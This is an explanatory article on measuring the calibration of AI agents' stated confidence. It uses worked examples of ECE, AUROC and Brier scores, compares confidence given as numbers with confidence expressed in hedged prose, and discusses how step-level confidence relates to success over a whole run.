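# Eliciting numerical confidence from AI agents for calibration research

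## What it means for an agent's stated confidence to be calibrated

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. To study how well agents judge their own work, researchers ask them to attach a probability to each decision, meaning any single choice that someone can check later, such as a chess move, a trade, an answer to a question or a submitted patch. This probability is the agent's stated confidence. Researchers collect many of these probabilities and compare them with what happened in each case. The agent's stated confidence is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% occur about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

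Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug and, just before submitting its patch, states an 80% probability that the patch will pass the project's tests. The outcome is whether the patch passes. Neither result proves the estimate wrong, because even when an agent is well calibrated, patches it rates at 80% fail about one time in five. Showing that the agent's 80% estimates are miscalibrated requires a record of many such estimates and their outcomes.

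The engineer who receives the patch can use the agent's estimate to decide whether it needs review. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy of automatically accepting patches with high estimates and sending those with low estimates to a human reviewer. If the estimates are calibrated and she merges a hundred patches rated at 80% without reading them, about twenty will be broken, which may be fine for an internal dashboard and unacceptable for a payments system. If the estimates are too high, more will be broken than she expects, and she won't be able to tell from the patches themselves. Kaddour and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex review that model's own patches for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software-engineering problems. The average stated probability of success was 73%, but the actual success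 rate was 35%, so an engineer who merged all hundred would have expected 27 failures and got 65.

Errors in the other direction also cost money, but less visibly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that poor calibration leads people either to trust an agent too much or to defer unnecessarily. Stated confidence also matters before any work starts. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on tasks in a computer terminal, treats it as a guide to how many turns to allow for a task and whether to hand the task to a stronger model. Every model tested overestimated its chances of success when given only the task description. GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 percentage points too high on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, while those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 and 41 points too high.

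### Ten patches and four measures

Suppose the coding agent submits ten patches. It states 90% confidence on five of them, and three of those pass. It states 60% on the other five, and three of those pass too. Six of the ten patches pass, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurred, is 60%. Let $p_i$ be the confidence stated on patch $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the patch passed and 0 if it failed, and let $N$ be the number of patches.

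Overconfidence is average confidence minus the success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

Here that is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence, which occurs in current models. Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 89% and was right 97% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% and was right 84% of the time.

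Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others in an average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven models from 2024 and 2025 together averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The nine-point gap combined heavy overconfidence on hard logic problems with underconfidence on easy science questions.

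Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with cancellation between confidence levels. It sorts the decisions into groups $b$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence $\bar p_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$ within each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

The 90% group has a gap of 0.30 and the 60% group has none. Each holds half the decisions, so ECE is 0.15. (The answer can change with the choice of groups, one of several ways in which ECE can mislead.)

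Neither measure asks whether the patches with higher numbers were the better ones. That is discrimination: how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its overall level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a plainer meaning than its name. Pick one success and one failure at random; AUROC is the chance that the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

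$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of successes and failures. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. In 6 of them the success had 90% and the failure 60%, in another 6 it was the other way round, and the remaining 12 are ties. AUROC is therefore (6 + 6)/24 = 0.5, no better than a coin flip. The half credit for ties matters more than it looks, because stated numbers are often round. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only strict wins, and applied literally to these ten patches it would give 0.25, although their text equates it with the standard area.

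Last, the Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

At 90%, the three passes add 0.01 each to the total and the two failures add 0.81 each. At 60%, the three passes add 0.16 each and the two failures add 0.36 each. The total is 2.85, which divided by the ten predictions gives a Brier score of 0.285. An agent that wrote 50% every time would get a better score, 0.25, regardless of the outcomes. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

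### Calibrated and useless

If the agent instead states 60% on all ten patches, ECE falls to 0, since 60% of them pass, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. But AUROC stays at 0.5 because every pair of patches is tied, and the engineer can't use the stated confidence to choose which patches to review. Similarly, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in a footnote to *Just Ask for Calibration* that guessing at random on yes-or-no questions and always reporting 50% confidence earns a perfect ECE.

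The reverse happens if the original numbers stay the same, five at 90% and five at 60%, but all five of the 90% patches pass and only one of the 60% patches does.

| Ten patches, six of which pass | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (three pass), 60% on five (three pass) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 90% on five (all pass), 60% on five (one passes) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.165 |

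The bottom row has the worst ECE, but it is the only one the engineer can use, because she can merge the 90% patches unread and review the others. Relabelling 90% as 100% and 60% as 20% would also fix its calibration. In the top row, the 90% and 60% patches fail equally often, so no relabelling can give it any discrimination.

The Brier score ranks the bottom row best because it depends on both properties. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), cites Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for these patches). The top row's score is 0.045 − 0 + 0.24, and the bottom row's is 0.085 − 0.16 + 0.24. The bottom row's penalty is 0.04 larger, but its credit is 0.16 larger, so its total is lower (0.165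 versus 0.285).

Real records come apart in the same way. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, and then try to resolve them. Across the 87 that survived an audit, its average stated probability was 0.617, and it solved nine, a rate of 0.103. ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351, again worse than writing 50% throughout. But AUROC was 0.714. Of the 17 problems rated 75% or higher the model solved 23.5%, against 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician with a limited budget should start at the top of that list and believe none of the numbers on it. (Nine successes is a thin basis for a ranking, and problems rated below 50% never entered the test.)

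Agents on more ordinary tasks sometimes show the reverse pattern, decent calibration with weak discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had generally improved on a simulated customer-service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, where some of the newest models did worse. These results appear on the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The most accurate agent there, at 80%, has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in predicting when it will fail.

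### Asking, and the alternatives to asking

Researchers can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write a number or, if they have access, by reading the probabilities it computes as it generates text. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities depend on the wording of an answer as well as its meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability between them even though they give the same answer, as the survey by Lin and colleagues illustrates. A false claim can also get a high probability because each word follows naturally from the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*

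Another method puts the same question to the model several times and measures agreement. With $M$ sampled answers $\hat Y_i$ and a chosen answer $\tilde Y$, confidence is the share that match:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat Y_i=\tilde Y]$$

Estimating confidence from how often repeated answers agree works well enough for trivia. For a coding agent, it requires running ten complete attempts to fix a bug, then deciding whether two different patches "agree" when both might work.

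Asking models to state their confidence became common largely because companies sold access through interfaces that returned text but no token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues cite GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as examples. Tian and colleagues faced the same limit and had to estimate the models' probabilities from ten samples per question. Asking for a number takes a few extra tokens and works with any model that writes text.

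### From single answers to agents

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, introduced the term "verbalized probability" and trained GPT-3 to produce one. Their training set held about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's answer and its success rate on questions of that type. The skill carried over unevenly to new kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the token probabilities scored better, at 0.104 against 0.155.

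*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and distinguished two probabilities that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged without a proposed answer. The researchers took P(True) from token probabilities and trained an extra output to predict P(IK), so the model did not write either number. P(IK) did well on the kinds of question it was trained on but was poorly calibrated on new ones.

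In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed that commercial chat models could do without the special training. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, often with half the ECE. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Stated confidence could still be poorly calibrated, however. GPT-4's had an ECE of 0.35 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. At about the same time, Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results. The models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was well below those values. Methods with access to the models' internals did only slightly better, raising AUROC from 0.522 to 0.605.

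All four studies scored single answers. The 120 papers surveyed by Lin and colleagues include almost no work on agents before 2024, but such work grows quickly from 2025. For agents, Kaddour and colleagues replace the probability that a model knows an answer with the probability that a whole sequence of file edits, commands and test runs ends in a working fix. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent write a confidence figure beside every action and scores each figure against the final result of the run (the complete attempt at the task). He does this because many different actions may be acceptable at any one step, so it is often unclear whether a step was correct. Before any training on the task, the small model he used, Qwen2.5-7B, had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments, which means its confidence figures barely separated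 successful runs from failed ones.

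## Numbers compared with confidence expressed in prose

Agents also express confidence when nobody has asked them for a number. After fixing a bug, a coding agent might write, "I've patched the date parser and I'm fairly confident this resolves the issue, though there may be edge cases around time zones." Suppose the agent also had to give the probability that its patch would pass tests it can't see while it works, and it wrote 0.8. If the tests then fail, researchers can use that number directly. Its squared error is 0.64, and they can group it with the agent's other 80% estimates to measure calibration.

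The closing message can't join that record yet. An analyst first has to find the hedge, decide which claim it covers and turn it into a number, and then decide what to do about all the patches that came with no hedge. (Bets are a separate channel again, since the size of a stake also carries confidence.)

### Finding the hedge and its claim

The easiest way to find hedges is to search for words on a list, but published lists differ. Suppose an agent writes that it is "fairly confident" in a patch but that "there may be edge cases". The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "may", "probably" and "unclear", but neither "fairly" nor "confident", so it misses "fairly confident". The list in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), made for counting signs of uncertainty in models' reasoning, includes "fairly", so it matches "fairly confident" but also "a fairly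 large file". Both lists match the "may" in "there may be edge cases", but also the one in "this function may return null", which describes the code and expresses no doubt about the patch. To handle negation, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "no" comes just before it. This rule excludes "not clearly", as it should, but also the hedge in "no, probably a race condition".

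A second language model can do the search instead, and it handles context better. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract the hedges from each sentence. On 300 samples that they labelled by hand, it missed no hedges, and 97% of what it extracted was correct. They had made the task easier by telling the models under test to use at most one hedge per sentence and by discarding sentences with more, a limit that agents' logs don't have.

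Even an analyst who finds every expression of confidence in an agent's transcript must guess what each one refers to. If the agent writes that its patch "resolves the issue", it probably means the bug in the ticket, but the hidden tests may check other behaviour as well. If the patch fixes the bug but fails the tests, scoring the remark against the tests will make the agent look overconfident, although the remark was true. Similarly, a doubt the agent expresses about time zones may not concern anything the tests cover. A long run also contains dozens of other hedged remarks, about which file is at fault or which library version is installed, and the data depend on whether the analyst takes the last one, the boldest one or some average. A requested probability, such as 0.8, avoids these problems because the request names the event beforehand.

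### Turning "fairly confident" into a number

People can agree on a verbal estimate while disagreeing about the probability it expresses. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%. This startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed a table in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6.

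Later research gives little reason to think that people share a table for converting words into probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models communicate uncertainty, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also take "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two are equally common. Speakers hedge more when they address someone of higher status, so some hedges express only politeness. A model trained on human writing and then trained to be polite and helpful could easily have picked up the same habit.

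For model output, researchers have replaced Kent's table with trained converters. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 10,000 hedged answers written by four commercial models and had five people rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100. A small model trained on such ratings predicted the average rating with a typical error of about 7 points, against 14 for GPT-5 when they asked it for a score. To build the test set, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level of confidence, which removed about three-quarters of the 50,000, and then kept only the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. The 7-point error therefore applies to hedges that people already agreed about.

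Researchers can also preserve readers' disagreement about what a hedge means by assigning it a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that each hedged answer seemed to express, and fitted a distribution to the replies. For the English answers, the average range was 39% to 61%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also gives each hedge a distribution, but takes the ratings from language models.

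All of these methods estimate the probability that readers infer from a hedge, but calibration researchers need the probability the agent attached to it, which depends on the task. Liu and Cohan estimated how confident 13 models were in their own sentences by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted each sentence. They then computed the average confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same hedge on other questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 points on new questions from the same task and by 26 points on different tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points. A table for converting hedges to probabilities that was built on trivia questions may therefore be badly wrong for bug fixes.

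Even the order of the hedges is unreliable. The ranking of Qwen3-32B's hedges had a correlation of only 0.27 from task to task. The correlation was 0.88 when "no hedge at all" counted as one of the hedges, so in that model at least, most of the stable information lay in whether it hedged and very little in which words it used.

Some of the loss happens when the model chooses its words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions with known probabilities and asked them to choose among seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. This problem persisted even when the prompt included the exact probability.

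Suppose everyone did agree on a table. Words would still be coarser than numbers, and Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured that cost in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into categories like those that words provide, including the ones that US guidelines recommend to intelligence analysts. Accuracy fell consistently, and the loss did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule. The Brier score shows where it comes from. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster reports $c$, the expected score is

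$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-y)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

so rounding adds $(c-p)^2$. With seven equal categories, a forecast of 0.99 becomes about 0.93, and its expected score rises from 0.0099 to 0.0135, more than a third worse. The average cost is much smaller, about 0.0017 if the forecasts are spread evenly over the scale.

The formula assumes that the original $p$ was right. If patches an agent rates at 87% pass as often as those it rates at 93%, merging the two groups loses no information. A model that answers in multiples of five has also already done some of the rounding. The tournament result is therefore a good reason to record numbers from forecasters whose small differences in confidence reflect real differences in outcomes, but the calibration study has to find out whether an agent's do.

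### Patches without a hedge

Missing hedges can distort a calibration estimate more than badly converted ones. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and 60 pass. It hedges on 20 of the 100, the analyst converts each hedge to 0.6, and 8 of the 20 pass. The agent doesn't state its confidence in the other 80, and 52 of those pass.

| Treatment of the 80 unhedged patches | Average confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence |
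|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Count each as 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Count each as 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The agent's measured overconfidence doubles or halves depending on the value the analyst assigns to unhedged patches. Leaving those patches out biases the sample, because this agent hedges more on patches that fail. AUROC is less sensitive to the assigned value because it depends only on how the patches are ranked. It is 0.58 for any value above 0.6, but falls to 0.5 if the unhedged patches are left out, because the remaining patches are all tied.

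Published results don't support assigning one standard confidence level to answers that contain no hedge. In a Columbia Journalism Review test from March 2025, which Ulmer and colleagues recount, ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its replies. Even if every hedged reply was wrong, at least 64% of the unhedged replies were wrong too. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) searched the reasoning that seven models wrote before answering hard multiple-choice questions. When the reasoning contained no hedge, the answer was right 96% of the time.

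Models also differ widely in how often they leave hedges out. In the same experiment, 53.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning texts had no hedge, compared with 0.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Part of that difference may come from summarising, because both companies release only a summary of the reasoning. A comparison limited to hedged answers would include about half of Claude's answers and nearly all of Gemini's.

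### Two comparisons that favour prose

Numerical confidence did worse than confidence expressed in prose in two large comparisons. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (May 2025), Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions. A single prompt asked each model for a short explanation, the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge if it was uncertain. The researchers deleted the number from each reply and gave the rest to a judge, Llama 4 Maverick, which scored how certain the text sounded from 0 to 1. Averaged over all 80 models, the judge's scores were roughly 10% better on both ECE and AUROC than the next-best method.

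The results for individual models look rather different from the average:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, hedges | AUROC, number | AUROC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.846 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
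| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.880 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.778 | 0.762 |

Prose has a large advantage over numbers in weak models. Among models that answered at least three-quarters of the questions correctly, the AUROCs for numbers and hedges rarely differ by more than four points, and numbers have the higher AUROC slightly more often. Hedges have a slightly better ECE for most of these stronger models, though DeepSeek-reasoner is a clear exception.

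Tao, Dong and colleagues offer an explanation for the high AUROC of the weak models. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, the judge gave such replies low confidence, and many of them were wrong. The judge's scores therefore helped predict errors even where the models hadn't expressed doubt. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, also saw the question and the explanation, and it answers 79% of these questions correctly itself, so it may have marked down some answers because they were wrong rather than because they sounded uncertain. The researchers instructed it to judge only how certain the model was, but they tested its reading of hedges only on a small set of artificial sentences.

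The measured calibration of hedges also depends on the example scores in researchers' instructions. In the judge's prompt, an answer beginning "I think" got 0.8, and one with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" got 0.6. Later that year, human raters in a study by an overlapping team (Tao, Yeh and colleagues) were given examples with "I believe" at 60 and "It might have been" at 30. Shifting the whole scale by 20 points could easily reverse an ECE comparison, but AUROC would stay the same as long as the order of the scores didn't change.

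In November 2026, Terranova and colleagues reported on 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They used a separate prompt for each kind of confidence and compared four signals: the probability the model computed for the answer letter, the agreement among ten sampled answers, a stated percentage, and a hedge that they converted into a distribution. The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed in order by agreement, hedges, and stated percentages.

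That is cleaner evidence against numbers, with some reservations. Terranova and colleagues scored the hedges with a version of ECE that spreads each answer over several confidence groups, whereas each percentage fell into a single group, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The models are small by the standards of late 2026. And beating the percentages did not make the hedges good. When the researchers removed the answer options and tested five of the models on open questions, the hedges had an ECE of 0.490 and an AUROC of 0.564, not far above chance. (They did not test percentages there.)

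Asking for confidence may also change the answer itself. The mean ECE of the letter probabilities was 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the model saw five examples of hedged answers and had to add a hedge. Asking for confidence in words made calibration worse in this case, and an analyst should check whether asking for a number does the same.

### Prose that nobody asked for

In both comparisons, the researchers asked for the hedges. Terranova and colleagues gave the hedge its own field in the reply, so every reply had to include one, just as it would have to include a required number. An analyst working from old agent logs has only what the agent happened to write, which may not include a hedge.

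Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared the two kinds of prose directly. They put short factual questions to their models under three separate prompts. One just asked the question, the next added an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and the last asked for a score from 0 to 100. The trained converter turned the prose into numbers. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, the averages over ten models come out as follows:

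| Form of confidence | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, no request to hedge | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Prose, with a request to hedge | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Stated number | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Requested hedges are better calibrated than numbers here and about equal in discrimination. Unrequested prose does worst on both measures, and its AUROC is inflated because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. Individual models vary a lot around these averages, so finding the better format for a particular model requires testing both. For Claude Sonnet 4, requested hedges had an AUROC of 0.82, while numbers had 0.49, no better than chance. For GPT-5, requested hedges had 0.53 and numbers 0.72.

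The best case for unrequested prose comes from Pandey and colleagues, who looked at the reasoning before the answer. They built a separate dictionary of hedges for each model, along with a dictionary of checking phrases such as "let me verify", and computed

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{\text{number of hedges}}{\text{number of checking phrases} + 1}$$

on the idea that a doubt the model goes on to check is less worrying than one it leaves open. Averaged over seven models and three sets of questions, this ratio had an AUROC of 0.751, against 0.745 for the stated percentage. Adding the two signals together, after putting them on a common scale, raised it to 0.790. So the prose held information that the number lacked, which is a good reason to keep the log even when the agent has to state a probability. The ratio is not itself a probability, however, and can't be 80% right about anything until someone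 fits it to outcomes. The same prompt also asked for the percentage, so these models were not writing entirely unprompted either.

All of this evidence comes from question answering. As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare hedges with stated numbers in agents' own logs. The closest studies do not examine hedges. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), which is not the similarly titled survey by Lin and colleagues, describes a pilot with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer-service tasks, using stated confidence and two measures based on token probabilities. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a model estimates the probability that a customer-service agent completed its task, either as a written number or through the probability of the word "TRUE". Researchers could add a direct test to either design with little extra work. They would run the same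 tasks with and without a required probability, convert the hedges in both sets of logs to numbers without looking at the outcomes, and count every run, including those with no hedge.

For now, the case for requiring a number from an agent rests on the data it produces. Each decision gets a value on the same scale, for an event the researcher chose, and missing values are easy to see. Some will still be missing. Tao, Dong and colleagues had to drop 17% of replies on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. Requiring a number also does not improve the agent's judgement. The Gemini 3 Pro agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues had to state one, and they still expected 77% of that model's patches to pass, when only 22% did.

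## The event each number refers to and the record kept of it

Suppose the coding agent's log has the line "confidence: 80" at step 14, where the agent edits a date parser. Nobody can score that number because the log doesn't record which event it refers to. The 80 could be the probability that this edit is correct, or that the run will end in a patch that passes the hidden tests. It could also be the probability that the bug is in the date parser, which was true or false before the agent started, or that the project's maintainers will merge the patch, which depends on people who haven't seen it yet.

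These events can easily have different outcomes in one run. Suppose the bug was in the parser and the edit fixed it, but a later edit broke another module, so the tests failed and the maintainers rejected the patch. A confidence of 0.8 then has a squared error of 0.04 if it referred to the edit or the location of the bug, and 0.64 if it referred to the tests or the merge.

| Event | What settles it | Main difficulty |
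|---|---|---|
| This step is correct | A person or program that judges the step | Several different steps may be acceptable |
| This run will succeed | The test log after submission | One outcome covers the whole run |
| A hidden fact is true (the bug is in the parser) | The maintainers' own fix | Somebody has to know the answer |
| A future event will happen (a merge within seven days) | The project's page on the eighth day | The researcher has to wait |

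A confidence score about one event can look bad when researchers score it against another. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research hard questions on the web and give a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. They then compared the scores with whether the final answer was right. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent gave 70% and 65% while it searched for headmasters turned ambassadors, then changed direction twice, found the man and finished at 95%. Li and colleagues read the early scores as judgements of search directions that the agent then dropped. Across all the models and question sets, stated confidence predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through a run and 0.85 at the end. If the early scores were about the current search,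 the 0.60 is weak evidence of how well the agent judged that search.

Even "this run will succeed" needs a more detailed definition. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes asking the model for the probability that it will ultimately succeed before it uses up its 70 tool calls, so a fix on the 71st call would count as a failure. The prompt in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* lists partial completion, skipped confirmations and actions nobody asked for as failures. Without such a list, an agent that did nine-tenths of the job could sincerely answer 90%.

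The request should also name the check that settles the outcome, such as the hidden tests, since a patch can fix the bug and still fail them. The agent's number then refers to whether the patch passes the tests, although the engineer mostly cares whether it works.

### Steps with no single right answer

At step 14 the agent could edit the parser, write a test that reproduces the bug, or look for other code that calls the parser. All three are sensible, and a researcher with a reference solution can't mark two of them wrong just because the reference took the other route. For this reason, Hathidara has the agent state at each step the probability that the whole run will succeed, given the history $h_t$ so far:

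$$c_t \approx \Pr(Y=1 \mid h_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the stated confidence at step $t$, and $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. All steps in a run share the same $Y$, so forty steps from one run amount to far fewer than forty independent tests. A sound step in a failing run also gets $Y = 0$, which is fair as long as the agent knew it was forecasting whether the whole run would succeed.

Judging a number by the outcome of the run is less fair when the number describes a single step. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to compute a confidence for each step from the token probabilities of the agent's reasoning, and to test its calibration using the run's outcome as a weak label. A poor result could mean that the confidence measure is bad, or that a good step belonged to a run that failed for another reason.

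Researchers who label steps have to write rules for ambiguous cases, and these rules differ. *CodeTracer* (2026) has annotators mark an ambiguous step, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect. *HINTBench* (2026) has them classify a risky step by the error made there and ignore its consequences. The same agent could look overconfident about its steps under a strict rule and well calibrated under a lenient one.

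A wrong step also doesn't always make the run fail. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators mark the errors in 50 failed runs and found 381, more than seven per run. They held one error in each run responsible for the failure. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% did no harm, such as miscounting four search results as two when nothing depended on the count. Since all 50 runs failed, the sample leaves out every run in which the agent recovered completely.

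Success after an error can be rare, though. Lin and colleagues ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household with a built-in planner that gives the number of moves left to the goal. After its first error, an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B got back to its earlier distance from the goal 60% of the time, but only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

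For now, we can assume that steps have clear labels and that one wrong step ruins the run. If a run has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, then in 100 runs each step goes wrong in five. The number of successful runs depends on how often different steps go wrong in the same run.

| How the errors fall | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All in the same five runs | 95 |
| Independently | 60 |
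| Never two in the same run | 50 |

An agent that states 95% at every step is perfectly calibrated about its steps in all three cases. Multiplying its ten confidences gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ as the probability that every step is correct, but this is right only if the errors are independent. A researcher can't determine which case applies from the step confidences alone.

Lin and colleagues set this out formally. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is correct. Step confidence is calibrated if

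$$\Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the agent states. A forecast of the run, $\hat R(h_t)$, is calibrated if, at each step $t$ taken separately,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat R(h_t) = r) = r$$

Their proof that the first property doesn't imply the second uses two steps that both depend on the same flip of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, and so does the run. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the run never does. An agent that states 50% at each step is calibrated on the steps in both cases, but the product of its numbers, 25%, doesn't match the run's success rate in either case.

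There is a product that always works. Let $R$ be the probability that the run succeeds, and let $q_t$ be the probability that step $t$ is right given that every earlier step was right. Then

$$R = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$$

for a run of $T$ steps. When all the errors fall in the same five runs, $q_1$ is 0.95 and every later $q_t$ is 1. When no run has two errors, $q_t$ falls from 0.95 at the first step to 50/55, or 0.91, at the tenth. The difference between $q_t$ and the ordinary success rate $p_t$ of the step is

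$$q_t - p_t = \rho_t \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{t-1}}{R_{t-1}}}$$

where $R_{t-1}$ is the share of runs with no error so far and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between getting step $t$ right and having made no error before it. The last factor is 0.23 when 95% of runs are still free of errors and 2 when only 20% are. The same correlation therefore matters almost nine times as much late in a long run.

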